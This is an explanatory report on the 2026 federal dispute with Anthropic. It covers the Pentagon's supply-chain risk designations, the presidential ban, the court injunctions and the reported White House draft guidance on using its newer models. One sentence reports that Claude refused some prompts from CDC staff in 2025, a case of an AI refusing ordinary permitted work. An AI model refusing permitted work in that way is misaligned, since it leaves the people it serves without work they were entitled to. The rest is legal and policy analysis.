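# The 2026 White House draft guidance on federal use of Anthropic's models despite the supply-chain risk designation

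## How Anthropic came to be barred from federal work

In late February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company. The following week, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 28 April, the news outlet Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that designation and adopt Anthropic's newer models. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the draft guidance is unpublished.

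A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that buying from a company exposes government systems to sabotage or subversion. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, made that finding against Anthropic under two statutes. The finding arose from a contract dispute over whether a company that sells AI to the military may rule out particular uses of it.

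### Claude in government before the dispute

Dario Amodei and other leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, quit and formed Anthropic in 2021 (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Anthropic's main product is Claude, a large language model, which is software that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, analyze documents and write code. With access to other tools, Claude can also work through a task without a person directing each step. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses and the public. The company and Amodei, its chief executive, also campaign on AI safety.

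American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since November 2024, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the earlier of two rulings in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of the dispute. The agencies got it through Palantir, a data analytics contractor. At the launch, the companies described using Claude to sift large volumes of data, review documents and prepare for operations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024). Anthropic says it began supporting the military earlier, in June 2024.

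In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers and that can, for example, analyze documents marked Top Secret. More approvals and deals followed that year:

- In June the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, cleared Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified work.
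- In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement to build prototypes, with a ceiling of $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar contracts.
- In August the GSA announced that any agency in the executive, legislative or judicial branch could have Claude for up to a year for $1.

Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon's own security agency granted after 18 months of vetting.

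Claude Gov came with a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do. The policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In its second ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The court also found that the Pentagon identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. The government's lawyers did point to one earlier problem, in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with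 the agency to fix the problem.

### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new internal platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models (Department of War, 2026). *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that the Pentagon launched the platform on 9 December with Google's Gemini. During the talks with Anthropic, Pentagon negotiators told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a contract term under which the vendor sets no limits of its own on lawful government use.

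Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. It still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved.

The reasons for the two restrictions differ. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, based the weapons restriction on reliability. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracies, and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that today's best models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, took much the same view, calling Anthropic's limits "reasonable"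 and large language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings".

Anthropic also raised reliability as an objection to surveillance, arguing that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei's main public objection, though, was that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable AI could automatically combine them into a full picture of every person's life. Better models would make this problem worse, although they would eventually resolve the objection about weapons.

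The Pentagon said it would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told reporters in early February that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then stop it from doing the department's work. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called that idea a false narrative and said the department asked only to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026).

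If Parnell was right, the two restrictions would not have hindered the military, and Anthropic maintained that, to its knowledge, they had never affected a mission. The dispute was partly about who would interpret the restrictions in hard cases. Michael later testified in writing that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He took this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Anthropic denied wanting such a role and testified that it had proposed contract language disclaiming one. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any limits beyond the usage policy. Still, it was plausible to worry that a commander would have to call a vendor for an exception, and this was the Pentagon's most concrete argument.

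Anthropic had a similar problem with the word "lawful". Amodei objected that the law permits too much surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law could not satisfy him.

### From the January memo to the ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy. In an AI strategy memo, he wrote that the Department of War must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

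Meanwhile, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December until 4 March. In a long message on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposed safeguards were based on how its models behave and where they fail, and that he did not want to second-guess how the military conducted operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the talks as "cordial and amicable", and Michael did not dispute this in court.

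The tone was different in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. News stories based on unnamed sources described both positions, and both men complained about the coverage in their emails. By late February, Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying the new military network, according to the Associated Press' *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company’s AI* (2026).

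Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government has not contested, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and that no vendor would hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or open to tampering. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

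Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying that the Pentagon's latest contract language was presented as a compromise but included legal wording that would let the military set the safeguards aside at will. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. Both sides agreed throughout that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and Amodei promised a smooth handover if it chose another contractor.

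### Two posts and two letters

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and that the government would not do business with the company again. In this post, which is the presidential directive, he gave agencies "like the Department of War" that already relied on Anthropic's products six months to phase them out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

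A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In the post, called the Hegseth directive in this report, he ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. The Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months. Nextgov noted that Hegseth did not explain why a supply-chain risk could stay on classified networks for that long.

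Anthropic answered the same evening that it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House and would fight any designation in court. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it also told customers that Hegseth had no legal power to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just criticized the threats against Anthropic and suggested that most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines.

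Civilian agencies that were not party to the contract dispute acted on the president's post at once. The GSA ended the $1 deal that evening and took Claude off USAi, the government's shared AI platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, and on 2 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Treasury was dropping it too.

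The Pentagon put its reasons in writing on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. In a four-page memo, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He attributed the danger to the negotiations, saying that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it claimed an approval role and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He added that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He later said he meant a remark by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. Before any of the penalties, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to such use.

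Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth that day, both dated 3 March. One was based on 10 U.S.C. 3252, a statute on the Pentagon's national security systems, and the other on 41 U.S.C. 4713, a procurement statute for executive agencies. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that it did not receive the written determination behind the second letter until 19 March.

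The same day, a news site also hurt the chances of a settlement by publishing an internal message that Amodei had written to staff on 27 February, in which he called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the message's tone, described recent talks with the Pentagon as productive, and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover. He also wrote that the company saw no choice but to sue. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in the district court in San Francisco and the Section 4713 designation in the appeals court in Washington (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

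On 7 April, with both cases pending, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), a program giving selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so agencies that had cut off Anthropic five weeks earlier had a pressing reason to want its newest model.

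## What the designation and the bans forbade, and what was in force in April 2026

In April 2026, whether an agency that wanted Mythos Preview could lawfully deal with Anthropic depended on which agency it was. The government had taken four separate actions against the company within a week, though news reports often describe a single ban. The four were the presidential directive, the Hegseth directive, and designations under two different statutes. Agencies also issued instructions to carry out the president's order. By late April, the courts had suspended most, but not all, of these measures.

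### The president's order and the agencies that followed it

The presidential directive was the broadest measure, covering every federal agency and every use of Anthropic's technology, however remote from the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer have used Claude to design its website. Trump set no end date for the ban, and the six months he allowed some agencies were only for finding a replacement.

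Trump cited no statute either. An agency normally has to use a formal process, suspension or debarment, to shut a company out of federal contracts. That process gives the company notice and a chance to object, but Anthropic got neither.

OMB, the White House office that issues management rules to agencies, would usually turn such an order into detailed instructions. Agencies seem to have heard little from it in March. AI staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote in a 2 March email that officials were "still awaiting more detailed federal guidance", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. More than two weeks later, technology officials at several agencies still had only the president's post to work from.

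Anthropic asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to bind the Executive Office of the President, which includes OMB, because of its likely role in carrying out the directive. The court refused on 26 March because nothing in the record showed that the office had taken any action. Government Executive's *White House is drafting plans to permit federal Anthropic use* (2026) mentions a White House order for a governmentwide phaseout, which appears to mean Trump's post. If OMB issued a written directive in March, it was not in the evidence before the court.

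Without central instructions, agencies worked out their own responses. GSA took the most important step, because other agencies buy through it. It took Claude off USAi and removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of products at prices GSA has already negotiated. Sales through the schedule exceeded $52.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The removal closed the simplest route to Claude but not every route, because Anthropic also reached agencies through Palantir, Amazon and Google.

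The government later gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California its internal records of how other agencies responded:

- HHS disabled its department-wide Claude service and told staff to look for alternatives.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude "until further guidance is received".
- Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to keep all staff away from Anthropic's tools.
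- Several offices of the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products from their systems.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. It also sent the company stop-work orders.

Some departments switched suppliers within days. The State Department moved StateChat, its in-house chatbot, from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). The head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that the agency and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were dropping Anthropic. At Treasury, about 100 engineers had used Anthropic's products to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google.

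Agencies also disagreed about how long they had. NASA told FedScoop that it would meet "the six-month phase out requirement", while the Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude shortly after the president's post. The post supports both readings, because it gave six months to agencies "like the Department of War" and Trump never said which agencies that included.

It is hard to say how much federal work this interrupted. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' published lists of AI uses for 2025 and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The true share is almost certainly higher, since the lists leave out the Pentagon, national security uses and most research, and agencies do not always name the model behind a product.

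### The ban on doing business with Anthropic

The Hegseth directive banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic, with no end date and no exception for civilian work. Read literally, it barred a company that used Claude to run its customer service chatbot from selling boots to the Army.

The government did not defend this ban in court. At a hearing on 24 March, its lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that he knew of no statute that let Hegseth impose it, and agreed that Hegseth's statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He said the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors over dealings with Anthropic unrelated to their Pentagon work. When the judge asked why Hegseth had published the statement, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." The government still would not agree to a court order against the ban, because the Pentagon was "continuing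 to assess the situation".

Contractors could not have known any of this in early March. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) told clients that the designation forced companies seeking Pentagon business to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. It also reported Anthropic's narrower view that a designation could cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, and warned that nobody yet knew how contracting officers would treat that view. The ban was a statement with no legal force, but it still did considerable damage to Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about the relationship, and three deals worth over $180 million in total fell through.

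### The Section 3252 designation

Both designations rest on statutes. Section 3252, titled *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* in the U.S. Code, gives its power only to the secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. They can use it only to protect national security systems, which are computer systems for purposes such as intelligence work, commanding forces or operating a weapon. The power also covers information technology that the Pentagon buys to put into such a system.

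Congress defined a supply-chain risk here as the danger that an "adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" one of these systems in order to spy on it or to disrupt or degrade it. A typical example would be malicious code hidden in a component. The definition does not obviously cover a supplier that is merely expensive, unreliable or difficult to negotiate with. Whether an American company in a contract dispute can count as an "adversary" became one of the main issues in the San Francisco lawsuit.

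An official who makes this finding can exclude the supplier from bidding on the work in question, or tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor. The official must first consult procurement staff or other relevant officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congressional committees must also receive a notice explaining why milder measures would not be enough. Section 3252 does not require that the company be warned. Hegseth's letter took effect immediately and had no end date, though it gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal.

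At the March hearing, the government's lawyer read the designation narrowly. He said it barred Anthropic from serving as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems. Under that reading, a contractor could still write software for such a system with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under an ordinary license.

The Pentagon's own instructions went much further. On 5 March its chief information officer told the department's leaders to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, by 1 September. He also applied the ban to all contracts with defense companies. "All systems" includes ordinary office networks, which Section 3252 does not cover, so the Pentagon needed some other authority for much of what he ordered.

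### The Section 4713 designation

Section 4713, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, is broader than Section 3252. The head of any executive agency can use it, and it covers almost all information technology, including cloud services, software, and services that involve technology only incidentally. Its definition of the risk is also wider because the threat can come from "any person", whereas Section 3252 requires an adversary, and can include extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product. Section 4713 is therefore easier to apply to an American company, although the harmful act must still be aimed at surveillance, disruption or some similar manipulation.

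In return, Congress required more procedure. The agency's acquisition and information chiefs must jointly recommend the step. The agency must then notify the company and give it 30 days to respond, and the agency head must consider any response before making a written determination. As with Section 3252, the agency head must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and explain this to Congress. The determination must also specify whether it covers one purchase or a class of purchases.

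Hegseth used a faster procedure for urgent national security needs, which allows an agency head to decide first and notify the company later. The agency head then has 60 days from the determination to act on it, and must complete the skipped steps as soon as practicable. Hegseth made his determination on 3 March, so the 60 days ended on 2 May, four days after the Axios report. Section 4713 sets no expiry date for a determination, but the agency head must review it every year.

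An agency head can use this power only in what Congress called a "covered procurement", not to ban a company generally. The term roughly means a purchase where supply-chain risk is already part of the specifications, the scoring of bids, the judgment of whether a supplier is responsible, or the contract terms. The available actions are much the same as under Section 3252. The agency head can exclude a supplier from the purchase or keep it out of subcontracts.

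### Whether the Pentagon's finding binds other agencies

Press accounts differ on how widely a Section 4713 finding applies. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* described the section as covering "the federal government as a whole" and linked it to Trump's order. That is correct in the sense that every agency head can use the power, but it does not mean that one can use it on behalf of all the others.

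Nothing in Section 4713 requires one agency to comply with another's exclusion. An agency head acts on a recommendation from that agency's own acquisition and information chiefs. The U.S. Code also makes the same agency head responsible for reviewing the exclusion each year and amending it if necessary.

Congress did write such a requirement elsewhere in the law that created Section 4713, U.S. Congress' *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018* (2018). The law set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies with a chair from OMB, which can recommend that the government exclude a supplier or remove its products. Three officials can turn a recommendation into an order:

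- the secretary of homeland security, for civilian agencies
- the secretary of defense, for the Pentagon and most national security systems
- the director of national intelligence, for the intelligence agencies and the most sensitive intelligence systems

Agencies "shall comply" with these orders. If the three officials together exclude a supplier from the whole government, GSA must remove it from governmentwide contracts. It would be odd for Congress to create this procedure if a single agency head could get the same result under Section 4713. Hegseth's letters cited Sections 3252 and 4713, not the council's procedure, and even that procedure would not have let him control what a civilian agency buys for ordinary use.

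The federal appeals court in Washington read the finding the same way. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April describes it as barring Anthropic from supplying "the Department", and notes that the company's losses could grow if other agencies "follow the Department's lead". That would make no sense if the same ban already covered those agencies. So the Pentagon's Section 4713 finding does not bind civilian agencies. It does cover the whole of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, which is part of the department.

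### What the March injunction stopped

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which stops a government action while a lawsuit is decided. The exact terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), a three-page document that accompanied her opinion:

- Seventeen agencies could not carry out the presidential directive or enforce anything they had already done in response to it. They also could not issue new instructions to carry it out, or leave old ones in place.
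- The Pentagon could not enforce the Hegseth directive, including the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.
- The Pentagon could not enforce the Section 3252 designation or keep any guidance that implemented it.
- The court postponed the effective dates of the Hegseth directive and the Section 3252 designation under 5 U.S.C. 705, which allows courts to delay agency actions during a lawsuit. It did not do the same for the president's directive.
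- The government had to report by 6 April on how it was complying, and Anthropic had to post a bond of $100.

Lin said the order restored the situation that existed before the two posts. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means. She suspended the order for seven days, until 2 April, so that the government could ask a higher court to intervene. The government appealed on 2 April but did not seek an emergency stay, and the injunction took effect.

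The next day, GSA (2026) withdrew its February announcement. It put Anthropic back on the Multiple Award Schedule and said it would offer the company's models in its chatbot, GSA Chat. It cited the injunction as the reason and did not suggest that the administration had changed its mind about the company.

The injunction covered seventeen agencies, including the Pentagon, GSA and many of the largest civilian departments, among them State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and HHS. It did not cover Interior or Labor, whose published records suggested to FedScoop that they also had Anthropic tools to remove. The president's order formally remained in force for agencies outside the seventeen. The injunction also did not cover the Executive Office of the President, but that office could not work through an enjoined agency to get around it.

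### The Pentagon's claim that its ban still stood

Hours after the injunction, Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, posted on X that Lin's order contained "dozens of factual errors". He said that the designation was "in full force and effect" under Section 4713 and that Lin had no jurisdiction over that section.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the injunction affected the Section 4713 designation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, told Breaking Defense that some lawyers he had spoken to thought it did not. On that view, Anthropic was in much the same practical position as the day before. He added that one could also read the order as stopping the Pentagon from enforcing that designation.

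The narrower reading seems to fit Lin's wording better. Her order names the Section 3252 designation and never mentions Section 4713, and she noted in her opinion that Anthropic was challenging the Section 4713 letter in a separate case. The broader reading has some support, because she forbade the Pentagon to do anything to "further the purposes of the Hegseth Directive". Hegseth had used that directive to order a supply-chain designation without mentioning a statute, and both letters carried out his order.

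On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation, which made the question less important. The judges had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during an active conflict. According to the court, the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude, and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. The Pentagon had not barred contractors from using Claude in their work for other customers.

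The appeals court also told both sides to address whether the government had taken any "covered procurement action" against Anthropic. The question was difficult for the government because Section 4713 authorizes only such actions. The judges set a fast schedule, with oral argument on 19 May.

Kilpatrick's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026) described "tension" between the two courts' decisions. The Pentagon could obey both because they concerned different statutes, but the result was awkward. It could not treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under Section 3252 but could still do so under Section 4713. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) correctly reported that the Pentagon's declaration remained in place while the injunction still blocked the wider government ban.

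### What applied on 28 April

| Measure | Whom it bound | What it forbade | Intended length | Position on 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology and any future business | Permanent, with six months' grace for some agencies | Suspended at 17 agencies; never withdrawn |
| Hegseth directive | Military contractors, suppliers and partners | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Permanent | Suspended |
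| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic as a supplier for national security systems | No end date | Suspended |
| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon and contractors on Pentagon work | Anthropic as a supplier or subcontractor | No end date, with yearly review | In force |
| GSA removal | Buyers using USAi or the Multiple Award Schedule | Getting Claude through either one | No end date | Reversed on 3 April |

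In April 2026, the Energy Department could buy Claude for programmers at a national laboratory. Its Idaho National Laboratory had been testing Claude for coding before the ban, according to FedScoop. Energy is one of the seventeen agencies, so it could not refuse Claude because of the president's post or keep stop-work orders that depended on the post. The Pentagon's Section 4713 finding did not apply to Energy, and Anthropic was back on the GSA schedule. Energy could still choose another product for ordinary reasons such as price. To exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, the energy secretary would have had to make a separate finding under Section 4713.

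Some computers at the nuclear weapons laboratories may count as national security systems. But only the Pentagon's leaders can use Section 3252, so Hegseth's designation would not have covered the Energy Department's systems even without the injunction. An order through the Federal Acquisition Security Council might have covered them, but neither of his letters was such an order.

A Pentagon office that wanted to buy Claude was in a much worse position. The injunction removed three of the obstacles, but the Section 4713 designation remained, and the department was treating it as a bar on all supply from Anthropic. The office's lawyers could have argued that a particular purchase was not a "covered procurement", but it seems very unlikely that a contracting officer would have challenged Hegseth on that basis. Even without the designation, Hegseth's January memo would have been a problem, because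 it required "any lawful use" language in AI contracts and Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions.

Offices already using Claude were in a less certain position. The Pentagon could no longer use Section 3252 or the Hegseth directive to justify the March instruction to remove Claude within 180 days, but it could still cite Section 4713 or decide to change suppliers.

The Pentagon had no ban in force against a military contractor using Claude to write code for a commercial client or a civilian agency. However, the Section 4713 designation barred Anthropic from being a subcontractor on a Pentagon project.

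The hard case was a contractor using Claude Code, under an ordinary license, to write software for the Pentagon. The government's lawyer had said this was allowed under Section 3252, but Section 4713 covers more kinds of technology, including technology incidental to a service. But its power over contractors concerns subcontracts, and buying a software license does not normally make the seller a subcontractor. The contractor had a good argument that it could use Claude Code, but little assurance that the Pentagon would agree. After the injunction, Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors* still advised contractors to proceed with "measured caution".

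### What was left to get around

When the draft guidance was reported, most of the big civilian agencies were already free to buy Claude. Civilian agencies had stopped using it because the president told them to, and the supply-chain risk designation had never been the legal obstacle for them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) nevertheless described the draft as a way for agencies to "get around" the designation.

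That order still mattered because Trump had not withdrawn it, and the injunction was temporary and under appeal. An agency that built Claude into its systems in April might have had to remove it if the government won. The injunction did not cover agencies outside the seventeen. Officials at the seventeen may also have hesitated to buy from a company the president had publicly attacked, despite the San Francisco judge's order. Written guidance from the White House could have addressed all of these problems. Government Executive's report, which relied on an industry source, mentioned the phaseout directive as well as the designation, which fits the idea that the draft was meant to address both.

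At the Pentagon, the designation itself was still the obstacle, and a White House document might not have been enough to remove it. Section 4713 leaves reviewing a finding and amending the exclusion to the agency head who made the finding, in this case Hegseth.

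## What the draft guidance was reported to contain

Two outlets, Axios and Nextgov/FCW, reported on the draft guidance from their own sources, but neither printed any of its text. Nextgov/FCW is a trade publication on federal technology, and its article also ran in Government Executive. Reuters' *White House drafts guidance to bypass Anthropic's risk flag* (2026) dates the Axios report to Tuesday, 28 April.

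### The claims and who stood behind them

Axios made four main claims, with differing support:

- The White House was developing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and take on new Anthropic models, including Mythos. (The only Mythos model at the time was Mythos Preview.) Axios credited this to "sources familiar with the matter" and did not say how many.
- Officials were also drafting an executive action on the government's use of AI. Two sources said it could, among other things, give the administration a way to "dial down" the fight with Anthropic.
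- One source described the aim of these efforts as to "save face and bring em back in".
- The White House was meeting companies from various industries that week to discuss the executive action and the best ways to deploy Mythos Preview. The meetings included "table reads" of possible guidance that could reverse OMB's directive against using Anthropic. Axios did not attribute this claim to any particular source.

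In film and theater, a table read is when the cast reads a script aloud together, so officials were presumably going through possible wording with company representatives. ONCD, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, hosted two meetings that week, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). These may have been the same meetings, though the article's two sources said they were about the security concerns raised by advanced models in general.

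It is unclear which OMB directive the guidance would have reversed. Axios may have meant the president's post, or something OMB sent to agencies but never published.

Nextgov/FCW separately confirmed the outline. Government Executive reported that one industry source told Nextgov/FCW about the guidance, and that a second person, the only source for this claim, said the administration was drafting an AI executive order that could partly address how the government uses Anthropic's tools. The article did not mention table reads. Axios and Nextgov/FCW may also have spoken to some of the same people, which would make the second report weaker confirmation than it seems. Reuters relayed the Axios story but said it could not immediately verify it.

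The White House neither confirmed nor denied the story. It told both Axios and Nextgov/FCW that it was working with AI labs to protect the country, that any policy announcement would come from the president, and that "anything else is pure speculation". Anthropic declined to comment. The word "speculation" did not rule out a real draft, since an official also used it to Axios on 20 May about an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and Trump signed a version of that order two weeks later.

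Still, even a real draft may never be issued. On 9 March, Axios reported that the White House was preparing an executive order that would do the opposite and remove Anthropic's AI from the whole government. By 1 May, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* described that order as something the White House had considered "at one point". It also reported that talks on the new approach were in flux and that no draft guidance was final. Four days later the White House was still "developing" the guidance, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

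### Other drafts in circulation

At least four other AI policies were in preparation in late April and May, and it is easy to mistake them for the draft guidance:

- A national security memorandum on AI, meant to replace one from the Biden administration. It would not lift the designation, according to ThePrint's *White House AI memo hits issues driving Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 30 April. Trump signed a memorandum on the subject on 5 June.
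- The executive order on AI and cybersecurity. In early May the draft named no company as a partner and would not have barred Anthropic from sharing information about cyber threats, according to Bloomberg's *US prepares AI security order that omits mandatory model tests* (2026).
- Language asserting that the government, and not the vendor alone, decides what counts as a lawful and appropriate use of technology it buys. Two sources described this to Nextgov/FCW, but it was unclear whether the language would go into an order, as Government Executive's *White House weighs reining in contractors’ control over how agencies use AI* (2026) noted.
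- A framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. Two sources told Axios that this was fairly far along, and one said the work had begun before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

The executive action that Axios linked to Anthropic on 28 April may have been an early version of the cybersecurity order. If so, officials seem to have cut any passage about getting around the designation within weeks. The readout that Axios described on 20 May covered cybersecurity and the review of new frontier models, with no mention of the designation. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, examined a leaked draft of the same order and described no such passage either. Alternatively, the executive action may have been a separate text that officials abandoned.

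### The two weeks before the report

The first sign of a change came on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, emailed technology and cybersecurity chiefs at Cabinet departments with the subject "Mythos Model Access". The recipients included officials at Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*.

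Barbaccia was answering agencies that had asked whether they could use the model. He wrote that OMB was working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He told them to expect more information in the coming weeks, but did not promise access, set a date, or say how the modified version would differ from the one Anthropic's partners were testing.

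Bloomberg published its account of the email on 16 April. The next day, an OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that OMB was making no policy changes on the matter, had no policy process under way and was not giving agencies access to anything (*OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*).

This denial came eleven days before Axios reported table reads of guidance that could reverse an OMB directive. Both accounts can be true. Barbaccia had written about technical safeguards, and the spokesperson described only the position at that moment. ONCD may also have been doing work that OMB did not count as its own policy process. But if the denial was accurate, either the draft was less than two weeks old when companies began hearing parts of it, or it began in another office.

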